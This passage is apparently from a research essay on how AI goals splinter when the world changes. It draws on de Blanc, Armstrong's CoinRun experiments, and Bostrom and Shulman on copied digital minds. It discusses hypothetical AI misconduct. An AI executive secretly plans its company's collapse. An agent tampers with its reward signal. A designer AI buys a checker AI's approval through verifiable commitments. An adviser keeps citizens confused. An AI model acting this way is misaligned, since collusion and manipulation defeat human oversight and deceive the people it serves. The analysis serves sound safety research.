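Franklin and colleagues think this can happen to every concept outside mathematics, because such concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together. Splintering differs from the lion case, where "lion" and "snow" keep their meanings and only the rule is uncertain. When a concept splinters, the description of the situation, *x*, also has to change to include something that nobody had thought to record.

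Some broken concepts have one clear successor. In his interview with Filan, Armstrong said that this was roughly true of mass and energy after relativity, but that temperature has two. One is the physicist's quantity, the rate at which a body's energy changes with its entropy. The other is how hot or cold things feel. On a winter morning a metal railing and a wooden bench can have the same temperature in the physicist's sense, but the railing feels colder. If someone asks an AI to keep them at a comfortable temperature, the AI can't work out from physics which successor to use, because that depends on why the person cared about temperature.

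An AI can also separate features that used to occur together by acquiring a new ability. Armstrong's toy example uses pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". As long as the face and the word always agree, a reward for "happy" pictures is unambiguous for practical purposes. Once the AI can change the text, it can write "happy" on a picture of someone who isn't smiling.

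### An agent that abandons its model of the world

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives an earlier, more mathematical treatment of the problem. An ontology here is an agent's model of what exists and how those things behave. Suppose programmers give an agent the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics. The new model may not contain atoms as distinct objects, so it is no longer clear which states satisfy the goal.

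One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal over the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, since these stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people care about changes in the world, and an agent might manipulate the signal instead of making them.

He proposed translating the goal. Let U be the utility function on the old states, and let φ be a map that gives, for each new state *s*, the probability φ(r | s) that it corresponds to the old state *r*. The utility of a new state is then

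U′(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U(r), summed over the old states *r*.

To find φ, de Blanc looked for a pair of maps between the old and new models, one in each direction, that let each model stand in for the other. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the same answer as predicting the effect directly in the new model. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should predict the same sensory inputs. A search program adjusts the maps to minimize the total mismatch.

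He tried this on a small case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers there are five squares. The best maps from ten runs of the search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and matched the new middle square with old squares 2 and 3 at about 50% each. The right-hand end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as most people would expect.

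The same map gives an odder answer if the goal is to stand in old square 2. The five new squares then have utilities of 0, 1, 0.503, 0 and 0. The middle square gets about half the value because its role in predicting movement is about half that of old square 2, although no one has considered whether standing there is half as good.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes infeasible for large ones. The map preserves predictions, but people's values can depend on differences that barely affect predictions. For example, a perfect forgery and the original painting behave alike in nearly every respect, but most people don't value them equally. Today's language models have no utility function defined over a list of states, so the corridor is only an analogy for them. De Blanc suggested studying how people reinterpret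 their own values when their view of the world changes.

### A numerical example

A goal can fail even if its concepts survive and a very good measure of it exists. Take how satisfied people report being with their lives, and how strongly they would endorse those lives on reflection. Measure both in standard units, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it, and suppose that the correlation *r* between them is 0.95. This figure is invented, and it is higher than one could expect from real surveys. For someone with a reported score of S, the predicted endorsement and the spread around it are

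prediction = r × S, spread = √(1 − r²)

If an AI chooses among the lives people now lead and picks one with a reported satisfaction score of +2, the predicted endorsement score is 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, with a spread of about 0.31. Choosing by reported satisfaction therefore works almost as well as choosing by endorsement.

Now suppose a new technology, perhaps a drug or an implant, raises reported satisfaction and does nothing for endorsement. If it adds *T* to someone's score, only the remaining S − T is related to endorsement in the old way, and the prediction becomes 0.95 × (S − T). An AI that chooses a reported score of +10 could be choosing any of these lives:

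| Reported score | Part added by the technology | Remainder | Predicted endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | 0 | +10 | 9.5 |
| +10 | 8 | +2 | 1.9 |
| +10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| +10 | 12 | −2 | −1.9 |

Without knowing *T*, we can't predict endorsement from the score of +10. The first row is also practically impossible, since on a bell curve nobody would get near +10 by ordinary means. If using the technology takes fewer resources than improving people's lives, an AI that searches for high scores will mostly find lives with a large *T*. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down when people use it for control. Franklin and colleagues treat it as one of the problems that concept extrapolation would have to solve.

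The old data contain some evidence that satisfaction and endorsement differ, because their correlation is below 1. If both follow a bell curve, about one person in 1,300 reports a satisfaction score at least a full unit above their endorsement. Those few people show the difference most clearly, but the result of Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggests that training could easily stop before such rare cases had corrected the learned goal.

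### Whether the words themselves change meaning

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that fresh data would not solve the problem either. He builds on the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about how a system can work out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. Spizzirri's "extended frame problem" is that any fixed encoding of values will fit badly in the situations that the AI's own operation creates, because the system can't anticipate what will be relevant in a world that doesn't exist yet.

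One of his examples is transparency. Developers train a system to be transparent, meaning that it explains its reasoning clearly. The system then becomes able to produce clear, convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. "Transparent" could now mean either clear or faithful, and the original training did not distinguish the two. Another example is consent. An assistant learns to get explicit approval before it acts. Later it becomes so much a part of people's lives that they trust it enough to approve things they would otherwise have refused. Its training encouraged that trust because trusting users are easier to assist.

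Spizzirri holds that this differs in kind from an ordinary distribution shift. Developers can detect a statistical change and retrain on new data. But if the categories themselves have changed, he argues, retraining on new preferences doesn't help, because people still express those preferences in the old vocabulary.

Part of this argument is convincing. If raters mark each explanation as "transparent" or "not transparent" and accept anything clear, collecting a million more ratings won't help, because the question leads raters to reward clear explanations whether or not they are true.

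This doesn't show that retraining can't solve the problem. Spizzirri describes both splits in ordinary English. Once someone has noticed that clear and faithful explanations can differ, developers can ask about them separately, although checking that an explanation is faithful may be difficult for other reasons. People have also successfully extended moral concepts in the past. One of Armstrong's favourite examples is the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. It went well beyond the original intent, but people can follow it step by step. Franklin and colleagues point out that parliaments spend much of their time clarifying concepts for new situations.

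These successes are less reassuring than they look. Women won a constitutional right to vote in the United States only in 1920, 144 years after the Declaration of Independence. We also judge the extension a success by values that it helped to form, and Armstrong concedes that what counts as extending a concept well is a value judgement. He thinks human rights were fairly easy to extend because the line between humans and everything else is relatively clear. People fight hardest where the line is unclear, as with embryos. He suggests that the concept would be much more complicated if Neanderthals had survived in large numbers. Advanced AI could quickly create many such intermediate cases.

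Spizzirri thinks continual updating is the right direction. He objects that each retraining replaces one fixed snapshot with a newer one. He leaves open whether anyone can build a system whose values develop continuously. On this reading, the extended frame problem mostly adds to the retraining lag, because someone has to notice that a word's meaning has split before new data can help.

Armstrong believes there is no true essence of human value for an AI to find. If there were, extrapolating human values would in theory have a correct answer. Without such an essence, he says, researchers can't show from theory that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail, so they have to find out by trying.

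### Measured results of concept extrapolation

Aligned AI wants a system to generate several candidate interpretations of its training data and then choose among them. Generating the candidates is difficult. Armstrong describes pictures of two digits, one above the other, that are either both zeros or both ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve of either digit would also be enough to tell the pictures apart. Which features the system should separate depends on which ones stop occurring together in new data. If new pictures show a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits are the useful candidates. The system needs access to the new pictures, but they don't have to be labeled.

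The company's early claims were hard to check. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman announced in a blog post that its technology could automatically separate the ambiguities in a set of training pictures. A reader who asked how it worked was told that the details would be in a forthcoming paper.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) first trained an agent in the usual way, with the coin always on the right. Their system, ACE, then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places and recorded the first 50 steps of each, without receiving any reward. It compared these recordings with the original training data to produce two candidate goals, which corresponded to going right and getting the coin. A "prudent" version pursued the average of the two. In the full version, a person would look at one picture for each candidate and say which showed the right goal. ACE then trained in the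 new levels for 100,000 steps, using the chosen candidate as its reward. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline that always moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a choice between the two | 71.70% |

The baseline is how often an agent gets the coin by accident while moving right. The standard agent beat it by only 3.63 points, which Armstrong and colleagues think is plausibly because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. ACE beat the baseline by 16.20 points and turned back for coins that the standard agent had run past. This is good evidence that ACE had a different goal and not just better skills.

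The result is still modest for a paper subtitled *Solving Goal Misgeneralisation*. Even the best version missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the figures don't show how many of those misses were failures of skill. The paper covers only one game, and its algorithm is proprietary, which makes the work hard for outsiders to repeat. No comparison agent practised in the new levels while pursuing only the wrong goal, so some of the improvement may come from practice, although 100,000 steps is very little compared with the 200 million in the original training.

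ACE also needed to explore the new levels before it could form its candidates. An AI in a changing world would get unlabelled observations as the changes happened, which is easier than collecting new human judgements, but it might have to act before it had seen enough. The final choice between ACE's candidates was easy because anyone who looks at two pictures from CoinRun can tell which one shows the agent reaching the coin. People choosing between two versions of consent or equality may disagree, or may not yet have a view.

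## Four cases where present moral judgements give no clear answer

People are especially likely to lack a settled view when a moral lesson worked only because some background fact was true. If that fact changes, two AIs that learned the lesson equally well can act differently. Armstrong devised the first of the four examples below, and philosophers have discussed the second at some length. The third combines published ideas with an invented story, and the fourth is entirely invented.

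### The chief executive and the teddies

In *Beyond the human training distribution*, Armstrong imagines a company that trains an AI to be its chief executive. The AI learns from examples of good and bad decisions by chief executives and the change in share price that followed each. Armstrong assumes the developers have ruled out obvious failures, such as the AI hacking the stock ticker.

The AI has the company make semi-sentient teddy bears, grown partly from cloned human brain tissue, as assistants and companions. It hands out prototypes at the annual shareholder meeting. The public reacts badly, the government bans further production, and the company closes for good. The shareholders now own the only such teddies in existence, which brings them prestige. The teddies are also good listeners, and they manage their owners' social media accounts so well that the owners become more popular,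 all as the AI planned from the start.

Armstrong finds two kinds of model splintering here, where old concepts stop working. One is the split between share price and value to shareholders. He considers this unexpected but not a moral surprise. People can estimate what the teddies are worth to their owners, compare that with the loss in share price, and check that the AI weighs the two sensibly.

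An AI would learn from past decisions that a higher share price is good for shareholders, which is true because all shares are alike and owners can sell them. Suppose 100 people each hold shares worth $10,000, and a plan would replace each person's shares with a teddy. Sixty of them would value the teddy at $20,000, and the other forty would consider it worthless. The plan raises the total value from $1 million to $1.2 million, but forty people lose their whole investment. An AI that had learned to maximise total value would go ahead, while one that had learned to leave no shareholder worse off would not. Both could have done equally well in training, because a rise in the share price benefits every shareholder in proportion to their holding. A survey of the shareholders would show who gains and who loses, and a rule on whether the winners must compensate the losers would then settle whether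 the plan should proceed.

The other kind of splintering concerns whether it is right to make the teddies at all. Until now, nearly everything that people have bred, owned or sold has clearly been a thing, an animal or a human being, so the rules for these categories rarely conflicted. The teddies fall between the categories. An AI that extended the rules for pets would make teddies as long as they lived well, while one that extended the rules against servitude would refuse to create beings to serve. Both AIs would have made the same decisions in every case in the training data.

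Armstrong feels uneasy about the human tissue, but he points out that people already have relationships with pets, which are less sentient than humans. He could decide either way, and he would first want to know whether the teddies suffer and what preferences or consciousness they have. If the teddies were in constant distress, both AIs should refuse to make them, and if they felt nothing, the worry about servitude would mostly disappear.

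But such information may be unobtainable. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Full Rights Dilemma* that AI development is likely to produce systems whose personhood is debatable. People who treat such systems as persons may sacrifice real human interests for beings that have no interests worth the sacrifice, while people who don't may commit grievous wrongs. He finds the questions even more perplexing when the possibly conscious being is subhuman or very different from us, and the teddies are both.

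Armstrong is fairly hopeful about how people handle such cases. He describes their values as "under- (but not un-)defined". Their verdict may depend on which analogy comes to mind first, or on how they heard the story, but they rarely reach a disastrous conclusion, such as that hacking the stock ticker is the moral thing to do. He thinks AI needs the same skill, even if it sticks to ordinary plans. A company might hire someone who spends the salary on making teddies at home. A superintelligence could foresee this and would have to decide whether avoiding it was worthwhile.

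Familiar moral judgements do cover part of the story. An executive who secretly plans for the company to collapse deceives its staff and investors, and most people would condemn that whatever they think about teddies. Armstrong grants that the AI is being manipulative, though it breaks no law, and he invites readers with firm opinions to adjust the story until it becomes ambiguous for them. That is reasonable for a thought experiment, but it gives little evidence of how common ambiguous cases would be.

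### Copies and votes

An AI would learn from present data that each adult citizen gets one vote. According to the blog post *how robots and monsters might break* (Schwitzgebel, 2015), principles like this one assume a community of stable, distinct individuals with roughly equal abilities, and moral thinking makes special provision for animals, infants and people with severe mental disabilities. Voting also relies on humans reproducing slowly. It takes about eighteen years to produce an extra adult voter, and parents can't be sure how their children will vote.

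Suppose that digital people exist, are conscious, and can copy themselves. In a city of a million voters, one digital voter makes two million copies. That person and the copies now have about two-thirds of the votes. After the election they could merge back into one person who remembers all their lives, as Schwitzgebel's "fission/fusion monsters" do.

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what people would accept if biological humans had similar powers. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a biochemical reactor, societies would probably limit reproduction, perhaps by requiring parents to post a bond or by issuing permits by quota. If people could duplicate themselves, constitutions would probably change so that elections didn't go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Creators might have to share their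 own vote with their copies. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, they may be acceptable for digital minds too.

Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

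In *New in Draft*, an excerpt from his paper *Strange Intelligence* (2026), Schwitzgebel considers two more rules: a waiting period and a yearly limit on copying. The table shows all four rules applied to the city, assuming that the copies always vote together and that nobody else makes copies.

| Rule | Voting power of the copier and copies | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| One vote for each individual | 66.7% | One person's private decision outweighs everyone else's votes |
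| Creator shares one vote with the copies | 0.0001% | Two-thirds of the residents have almost no say |
| Copies must wait seven years to vote | 0.0001%, then 66.7% | The takeover happens later |
| Each individual may make one copy a year | Above 50% after 20 years | The takeover is slow, and the rule restricts reproduction |

Schwitzgebel isn't satisfied with either of his rules. An eighteen-year wait seems excessive for minds that are already mature. He takes seven years as a typical wait for immigrants seeking citizenship, but thinks this could still lead to political chaos after a few elections. A limit of one copy a year would still allow a thousandfold increase in a decade. If a thousand people in the city cooperated, they and their copies would have a majority after ten years.

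He also considers making AI reproduction take as much time and as many resources as human reproduction. This would restore the background fact without changing the principle. AI persons could then fit into existing institutions, though they might find the limits needlessly restrictive. A society with enough control over its technology could try the same approach in other cases, for example by banning the teddies.

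Suppose two AIs have each managed electoral registers for years without a mistake, and then a citizen makes copies of themselves. One AI has learned that every person's voice counts equally, so it registers all the copies. The other has learned that nobody may gain power over fellow citizens by a private act, so it gives the citizen and the copies one vote to share. This difference could not have shown up in past elections, because nobody could create voters by copying themselves.

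Knowing how independent the copies are would help. If they are certain to vote the same way, a shared vote still records their opinion, but nobody takes the vote away from a husband who always agrees with his wife. If the copies then live separate lives for thirty years, a shared vote will look like mass disenfranchisement. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a post asking for proposals about democracy among copied minds, suggested giving copies the vote once they had diverged from the original. Another replied that people could design copies that don't diverge, and that evolutionary pressure would favour such copies. Even with perfect information about divergence, someone would have to decide how much divergence entitles a copy to its own vote.

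The answer also depends on what voting is for. *Ideas wanted* lists things people say democracy does, including treating people as equals, giving the government legitimacy, and stopping any group from holding power indefinitely. Equal votes for individuals can serve all of these purposes tolerably well when the voters are human, but in the city of copies they would let one group keep power for as long as it liked.

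Shulman and Bostrom's test is good for exposing prejudice, since a rule that people would never accept for humans needs a special defence when someone applies it to machines. It is less useful for choosing between a shared vote and a quota, because the test relies on judgements about humans who can duplicate themselves, and nobody has experience of such humans either.

Copying digital minds would cause similar trouble for a basic income, a regular payment to everyone that many people propose as a response to unemployment caused by AI. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds multiplied quickly, an equal payment would have to fall below what a human needs to survive. If payments instead went where they did the most good, they would go to minds with low living costs, because the money that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

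### When technology can rewrite what people want

An AI trained on present data learns to respect people's preferences, and to help satisfy them unless that would harm someone. This works because satisfying preferences is usually separate from changing them. Preferences change, but mostly slowly and for reasons that no assistant controls.

Bostrom and Shulman describe how advanced AI could make it easier to change what people and digital minds want. Powerful AIs might persuade people easily, new neurological technology might allow fine control of human motivation, and engineers might reprogram the goals of digital minds directly. People could benefit greatly if this helped them break unwanted habits, keep their commitments, and enjoy life more. Some people already pay for a drug that reduces their appetite.

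Suppose Ana wants to travel the world but would have to save for years. Her assistant could help her save, or it could arrange a safe treatment that would make her delighted to stay at home. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Outcome | Judged by Ana's present preferences | Judged by the preferences she would have afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| She saves and travels | 7 | 7 |
| She takes the treatment and stays at home | 2 | 10 |

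"Do what Ana prefers" recommends travel in one column and treatment in the other. The function u(o, p) measures how well outcome *o* satisfies preferences *p*, and p₀ stands for her current preferences. If her preferences stay the same, the AI can simply maximise u(o, p₀). But if her later preferences, p(o), depend on the outcome, the AI could maximise either u(o, p₀) or u(o, p(o)). If p(o) = p₀ throughout the training data, both rules recommend the same actions there, so two AIs could learn different rules and perform equally well on that data.

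Most people would probably side with Ana's present preferences. Going by her later preferences looks dangerous, because it may often be easier to change what people want than to give them what they want now. But present data also offer some support for going by later preferences, since people judge an education largely by whether the adult is glad of it, even if the child would rather have stayed at home.

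Ana might also ask for the treatment herself, because she is tired of wanting something she can't afford. Bostrom and Shulman warn that people may fail to foresee the drawbacks of such a change and then be unwilling to reverse it, because they would want to keep their new motives. Ana's later satisfaction would be weak evidence that she chose well, since the treatment would satisfy anyone who took it.

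Small changes could add up too. If each change leaves 95% of a person's values intact, only about 8% of the original values remain after fifty changes. The person may have approved every step, even though the end result would have horrified them at the start.

The problem becomes stranger when someone can create minds with chosen preferences. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. An AI that had learned to satisfy as many preferences as possible could do so using very few resources by making billions of such minds. A creator could also design minds that consent to whatever the creator has planned for them. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with genetically engineering children to have particular dispositions, which many people would find objectionable. They note, however, that parents could defer to a child's natural inclinations, while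 programmers may be unable to avoid choosing some of a machine's preferences.

Bostrom and Shulman later held that designing an AI's motivations is not generally wrong, but that informed consent is unreliable protection when someone has engineered that consent. They would avoid creating a mind that was likely to be miserable, even if it would approve of its own creation.

In Ana's case, it would help to know whether she sought the treatment freely, understood it, and could reverse it. For digital minds, Bostrom and Shulman suggest a further safeguard, which is to let an earlier saved version of the mind observe the effects of a change and then approve or veto it. The earlier version would know the results but wouldn't have the new motives. However, this would also give earlier selves a lot of power, and many adults would not want their fifteen-year-old selves to be able to veto their careers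 and marriages.

### An assistant when nobody needs to work

Much of the good conduct that assistants learn from is helping people with their work. A hypothetical translator, Tomas, uses an assistant for difficult passages in novels. Good help gets the book finished, and the fee pays his rent. If he relied on the assistant too much, his publisher might notice, or he might worry about losing his skills. Being useful to Tomas, keeping him from becoming too dependent, and respecting his choices therefore mostly require the same behaviour, because someone needs the translation and pays him for it.

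Suppose that machines do all work better and more cheaply than people, and that everyone receives a comfortable income. An AI can translate any novel perfectly in a second, but Tomas still translates every morning and asks his assistant for help. One assistant has learned that good help means producing a good result quickly, so it gives him the finished translation. Another has learned that good help builds a person's own abilities, so it offers hints and lets him struggle. Both could have earned excellent ratings from people with jobs, who wanted good results and also needed to stay competent. An assistant that had learned only to attract requests would be worse, because it might invent tasks to keep him asking.

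The finished book is of no use to Tomas if he wanted to spend the morning translating. Giving him hints instead would preserve his skill, but nobody needs that skill any more, so an assistant that withholds an answer he asked for may just be imposing its own idea of a good life. If he talks to the assistant for ten hours a day and says he is happy, respecting his choice means accepting a dependence that deadlines and colleagues would once have limited.

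Chess is a partial precedent. Computers have played better than any human for many years, but people still enjoy the game. Players welcome a computer's help when they study but consider it cheating during a game. Present data therefore contain the idea that the right kind of help depends on whether someone wants the result or the activity, and a good AI might apply it to Tomas.

This precedent covers only a small part of life, because most chess players have other sources of income, company and self-respect. Retired people and those who inherit fortunes are closer to Tomas's situation, but they live in a society that still depends on other people's work. Nobody knows how well a whole population would live if none of its work were needed, or how much people could rely on AI before regretting it.

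The assistant could easily get some of the missing information by asking Tomas what he wants from his mornings and whether, on reflection, he approves of relying on it so much. Evidence about how such reliance affects his friendships and health would take years to gather. The most useful evidence would be the judgement of people who had lived both with and without this reliance, which can't exist until many people have done so.

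### Discussion, agreement and experience

Philosophers and novelists have written about many of these situations, so a language model's pretraining data would include descriptions of them. In 1974, Robert Nozick described "utility monsters", beings that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Schwitzgebel mentions David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which people divide and merge, and the economist Robin Hanson's idea that someone might make a thousand copies of themselves to think over a difficult decision and then let the copies cease to exist.

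This is a serious objection to the claim that such situations are absent from the training data. A model trained on this literature should be able to recognise a case about copied voters and list the main considerations.

However, people can describe a problem without having settled how to judge it. In the discussion under *Ideas wanted*, one commenter wanted governments to outlaw the copying of minds, with severe penalties, while another said that any world without such copying would be hell. Someone else asked whether a mind that runs ten times as fast should have ten times the voting power, since a four-year term would feel like forty years. The reply was that this would give the rich more power if money could buy speed. A model could learn every argument in the thread without learning what people want, because they have not decided. Schwitzgebel also leaves most of his own questions open.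 He doubts that society will have well-considered policies before it has made a series of regrettable mistakes.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* reports that science fiction authors, AI researchers and the relatively few philosophers who have written on the subject tend to think human-grade AIs would deserve moral consideration similar to that owed to humans. These writers may not be typical of the public, and their agreement doesn't determine how many votes a copy should have. The paper also warns that moral intuitions and theories developed without AI might fail when applied to the "weird minds" that AI design could make possible.

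Some present texts could become misleading later. *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* argues that people should treat AI simulations of individuals as tools for specific contexts, which seems sensible for today's simulations. But if digital copies of people became conscious, an AI that had learned from many such texts to regard the copies as tools would be badly wrong.

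People have even less experience of these cases than agreement about them. When a country changes its voting rules, people see what happens and can revise their opinion of the new rules. Stories about copied people don't provide this kind of evidence, because the author decides what happens. If the stories usually end badly, that may only be because trouble makes a better story.

An AI that manages the electoral register has to do something with two million applications, even if citizens have no settled view on the question. It can't mispredict what they want, because in the earlier notation v(x) doesn't yet have a single value, so the error L is undefined. But whatever it does could settle the question before the citizens have discussed it. They might later form a clear view and find that they can't undo the result.

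### Principles that seem to carry over

Concern for suffering probably carries over best. Bostrom and Shulman would put great weight on reducing suffering, especially severe suffering, and they oppose creating digital minds that suffer for other people's entertainment. This principle depends on what a being experiences, so it applies regardless of the being's body or origin. It gives a strong reason not to make teddies that live in pain or copies that exist only to do miserable work.

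Applying a concern for suffering still requires knowing which beings suffer and how to add up their suffering. Bostrom and Shulman think two runs of the same conscious program contain twice as much experience as one. Someone who shares their concern for suffering but thinks an exact repetition adds nothing could reach very different conclusions about a million identical copies.

A second principle is that people shouldn't treat beings differently without a relevant difference between them. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* bases its main argument on this idea. Bostrom and Shulman argue that if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience, what they are made of and how they came into existence don't affect their moral status. But equal status need not mean identical treatment. They suggest, for instance, that the law might limit the political power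 of copies that someone had mass-produced illegally. The principle therefore rules out treating conscious copies as mere property but doesn't settle what voting rights they should have.

Ordinary objections to deception and coercion also seem to still apply. We don't need a new moral theory to condemn an assistant that secretly gives Ana the treatment.

Where principles conflict, people can sometimes look for an option that does well under all of them. Shulman and Bostrom imagine digital minds that get far more well-being from the same resources than humans do, and compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to the digital minds, and giving the digital minds 99.99% and humans 0.01%. For someone who cares only about total well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving everything to the digital minds. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good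 as giving everything to humans, because they expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth. The 90% figure is a guess, but the reasoning is sound if even a tiny share would make humans very rich. Power over the city is harder to divide, because a majority can't be shared.

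## How an AI with the right goals can still fail in a changed world

Suppose that people settled how to count copied voters and that an AI learned the answer perfectly. It could still do harm, because acting well also takes correct predictions. Write U(o) for how good an outcome *o* is, and P(o | a) for the probability that action *a* leads to it. An AI that wants good outcomes looks for the action with the highest value of

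Σ P(o | a) · U(o), summed over the possible outcomes *o*.

The rest of this section assumes that U is right. The AI still has to estimate P from its experience of the world before the change.

### How good predictions go out of date

An AI that schedules repairs to a city's power grid has learned that demand falls at night, so it takes lines out of service at 3 a.m. Then data centres and robot factories that run around the clock come to use most of the city's electricity, and the same schedule causes blackouts. Demand used to fall at night because people slept, and an AI that had learned this reason as well as the pattern would have had a better chance of foreseeing the problem. This is a mild case because checking current demand would also reveal the problem. When a change is harder to measure, an AI can keep relying on an outdated pattern for much longer.

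An AI with the right goal can also fail when its means of reaching that goal stops working. A university's AI might aim to help students understand their subjects, and assign many essays because, for years, students who wrote more essays understood more. Once machines write the essays, assigning more of them teaches students nothing. An AI that keeps assigning them behaves much like the maze agents that kept collecting useless keys. But those agents had learned to pursue keys for their own sake, while the university's AI would stop assigning essays as soon as it saw that they no longer helped. Until someone shows it that evidence, an observer may not be able to tell whether essays are its goal or only a means to it.

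Other AIs may also respond in ways that no human ever did. An AI that buys supplies for a hospital has always got lower prices by inviting more bids, because human suppliers undercut one another. If ten suppliers use copies of the same model, each copy can predict roughly what the others will bid, so inviting all ten to bid may not get the hospital a lower price than inviting one.

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI and includes a more extreme example. One AI designs machines and another checks the designs. The designer could commit itself to sharing its gains with any checker that approves its designs. Human conspirators have to trust each other, but a sufficiently advanced checker might verify the commitment by reasoning about the designer's code. An AI with good goals might rely on that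 checker because independent inspection had worked among humans. The example is speculative, but it illustrates how the record of human inspectors might be a poor guide to whether AI inspectors are reliable.

MIRI expects a rapid gain in capability to break many of the assumptions behind a system's safety at about the same time. If several of an AI's beliefs about the world similarly became false at once, it would see bad results without knowing which beliefs were responsible.

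### An adviser that informs citizens

The goal of a city's AI adviser is for citizens to govern themselves well. Before each referendum, it publishes reports on the question, because in the past citizens with more information made better decisions. The next referendum is on a flood barrier. Since the last referendum, persuasive AI has become cheap, and campaigners use it to fill every channel with their messages.

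Let A be the number of accurate items about the barrier already in circulation, M the number of misleading ones, and *n* the number of new reports. Each new report also gives rise to *k* misleading items, because campaigners quote its real figures and attach false conclusions. The accurate share of everything in circulation is then

s = (A + n) / (A + M + n + kn)

Suppose each citizen reads three items at random and sides with the majority of them. A citizen then judges correctly with probability s²(3 − 2s). In the old world, *k* was 0.1 because people only occasionally twisted a report, but in the new one it is 4 because an AI can write a separate version for every kind of reader. All the numbers are invented.

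| Situation | Accurate items | Misleading items | Accurate share | Citizens who judge correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old world, no new reports | 80 | 20 | 80% | 90% |
| Old world, 40 new reports | 120 | 24 | 83% | 93% |
| New world, no new reports | 80 | 80 | 50% | 50% |
| New world, 40 new reports | 120 | 240 | 33% | 26% |

The reports helped a little in the old world, but in the new one they turn an even chance of a mistake into a near-certainty, although every report is true and the adviser's goal has not changed. New reports raise the accurate share only if *k* is less than M/A, meaning that what each report adds to circulation is less misleading than what is already there. In the old world *k* was 0.1 and M/A was 0.25, but in the new one *k* is 4 and M/A is 1.

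An adviser that had missed the flood of persuasion would predict that 93% of citizens would judge correctly. A more careful one would count the 80 misleading items already in circulation, but if it still assumed that *k* was 0.1, it would predict 63%, when the true figure would be 26%. The adviser has to notice that the world has changed and also learn how other systems now react to what it does. It can't learn the latter from its old data.

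The AI could notice the error by writing down its prediction and then asking citizens questions with checkable answers, such as what the barrier would cost and which streets flooded last time. A survey of 100 people has a sampling error of four or five points, so a gap of 37 points would stand out. The gap would show that the prediction was wrong but not that the reports were to blame, since the campaigners might have been busier than expected.

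A trial is the obvious next step, but the adviser could badly misread the result. Suppose it posts its reports to households in half the city's districts, while misleading versions spread online to households in all of them. Every household then has 240 misleading items. Those that get the reports also have 120 accurate items, and 26% of them judge correctly. The others have 80 accurate items, and 16% judge correctly. The trial seems to show that the reports help by ten points, but 50% of households in both groups would have judged correctly if the adviser had published nothing.

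A better trial would vary the number of reports by topic, with many on the barrier and few on the next school budget, because misleading versions of a barrier report are mostly about the barrier. The adviser could also estimate *k* directly by counting misleading items that reuse its figures.

Once the AI knows that *k* is high, it can keep its goal and change its methods. It might print one short summary on the polling card, or arrange meetings where citizens can question engineers. Deleting everything misleading would raise the accurate share faster, but citizens who read only what an AI lets through are hardly governing themselves. Real readers choose sources they trust rather than picking at random, which would weaken the effect unless persuasive AI learned to imitate those sources.

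### Why false beliefs are easier to correct than wrong values

The adviser's mistake was detectable because its forecast failed. MIRI argues that wrong values don't show up in this way. Questions about how the environment works have something like a single answer. A system with a false belief makes wrong predictions, and reality "hits back", in Yudkowsky's phrase. Training penalises the wrong predictions, and the correction tends to fit with everything else the system has got right. Values have no single answer for training to push towards, because a system can coherently pursue any of a great many goals. If a goal leads to good behaviour in every test and bad behaviour elsewhere, the tests produce no error to correct.

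A malicious adviser might know that *k* is 4 and want citizens to be confused so that they leave decisions to it. It would publish the same forty reports and predict that 26% of citizens will judge correctly. Its forecast would be exact, while the well-meaning adviser's is off by 37 points. A process that corrected only forecasting errors would therefore improve the well-meaning adviser and leave the malicious one unchanged.

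Developers can penalise bad actions as well as bad predictions, though, and both penalties change the system by the same method. These corrections can also become finer over time. For example, a model that had learned never to lie could get a low rating for telling a murderer where his victim is hiding, and so learn an exception. Outside training, an AI with bad values may well meet resistance too, because customers leave dishonest firms and courts fine them.

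These replies weaken the asymmetry but don't remove it. A badly designed bridge falls down whether or not anyone understands the design, but bad conduct is penalised only if a person, or a model that learned from people, recognises it as bad. Better reasoning also tends to improve predictions in many fields at once, while nothing similar makes an AI that gets better at physics care more about people. Wrong values can therefore be corrected, but people have to supply the correction, and it is limited by their judgement.

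Correcting beliefs also has limits, because it depends on errors that people can survive and observe. MIRI accepts that people can learn a lot from weaker systems, but they can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone. Less extreme errors can also limit later correction. If the city rejects a barrier that it needed, it may suffer one bad flood and vote again. But if misled citizens vote to abolish elections, the adviser may learn exactly what *k* is and never have another referendum in which to use that knowledge.

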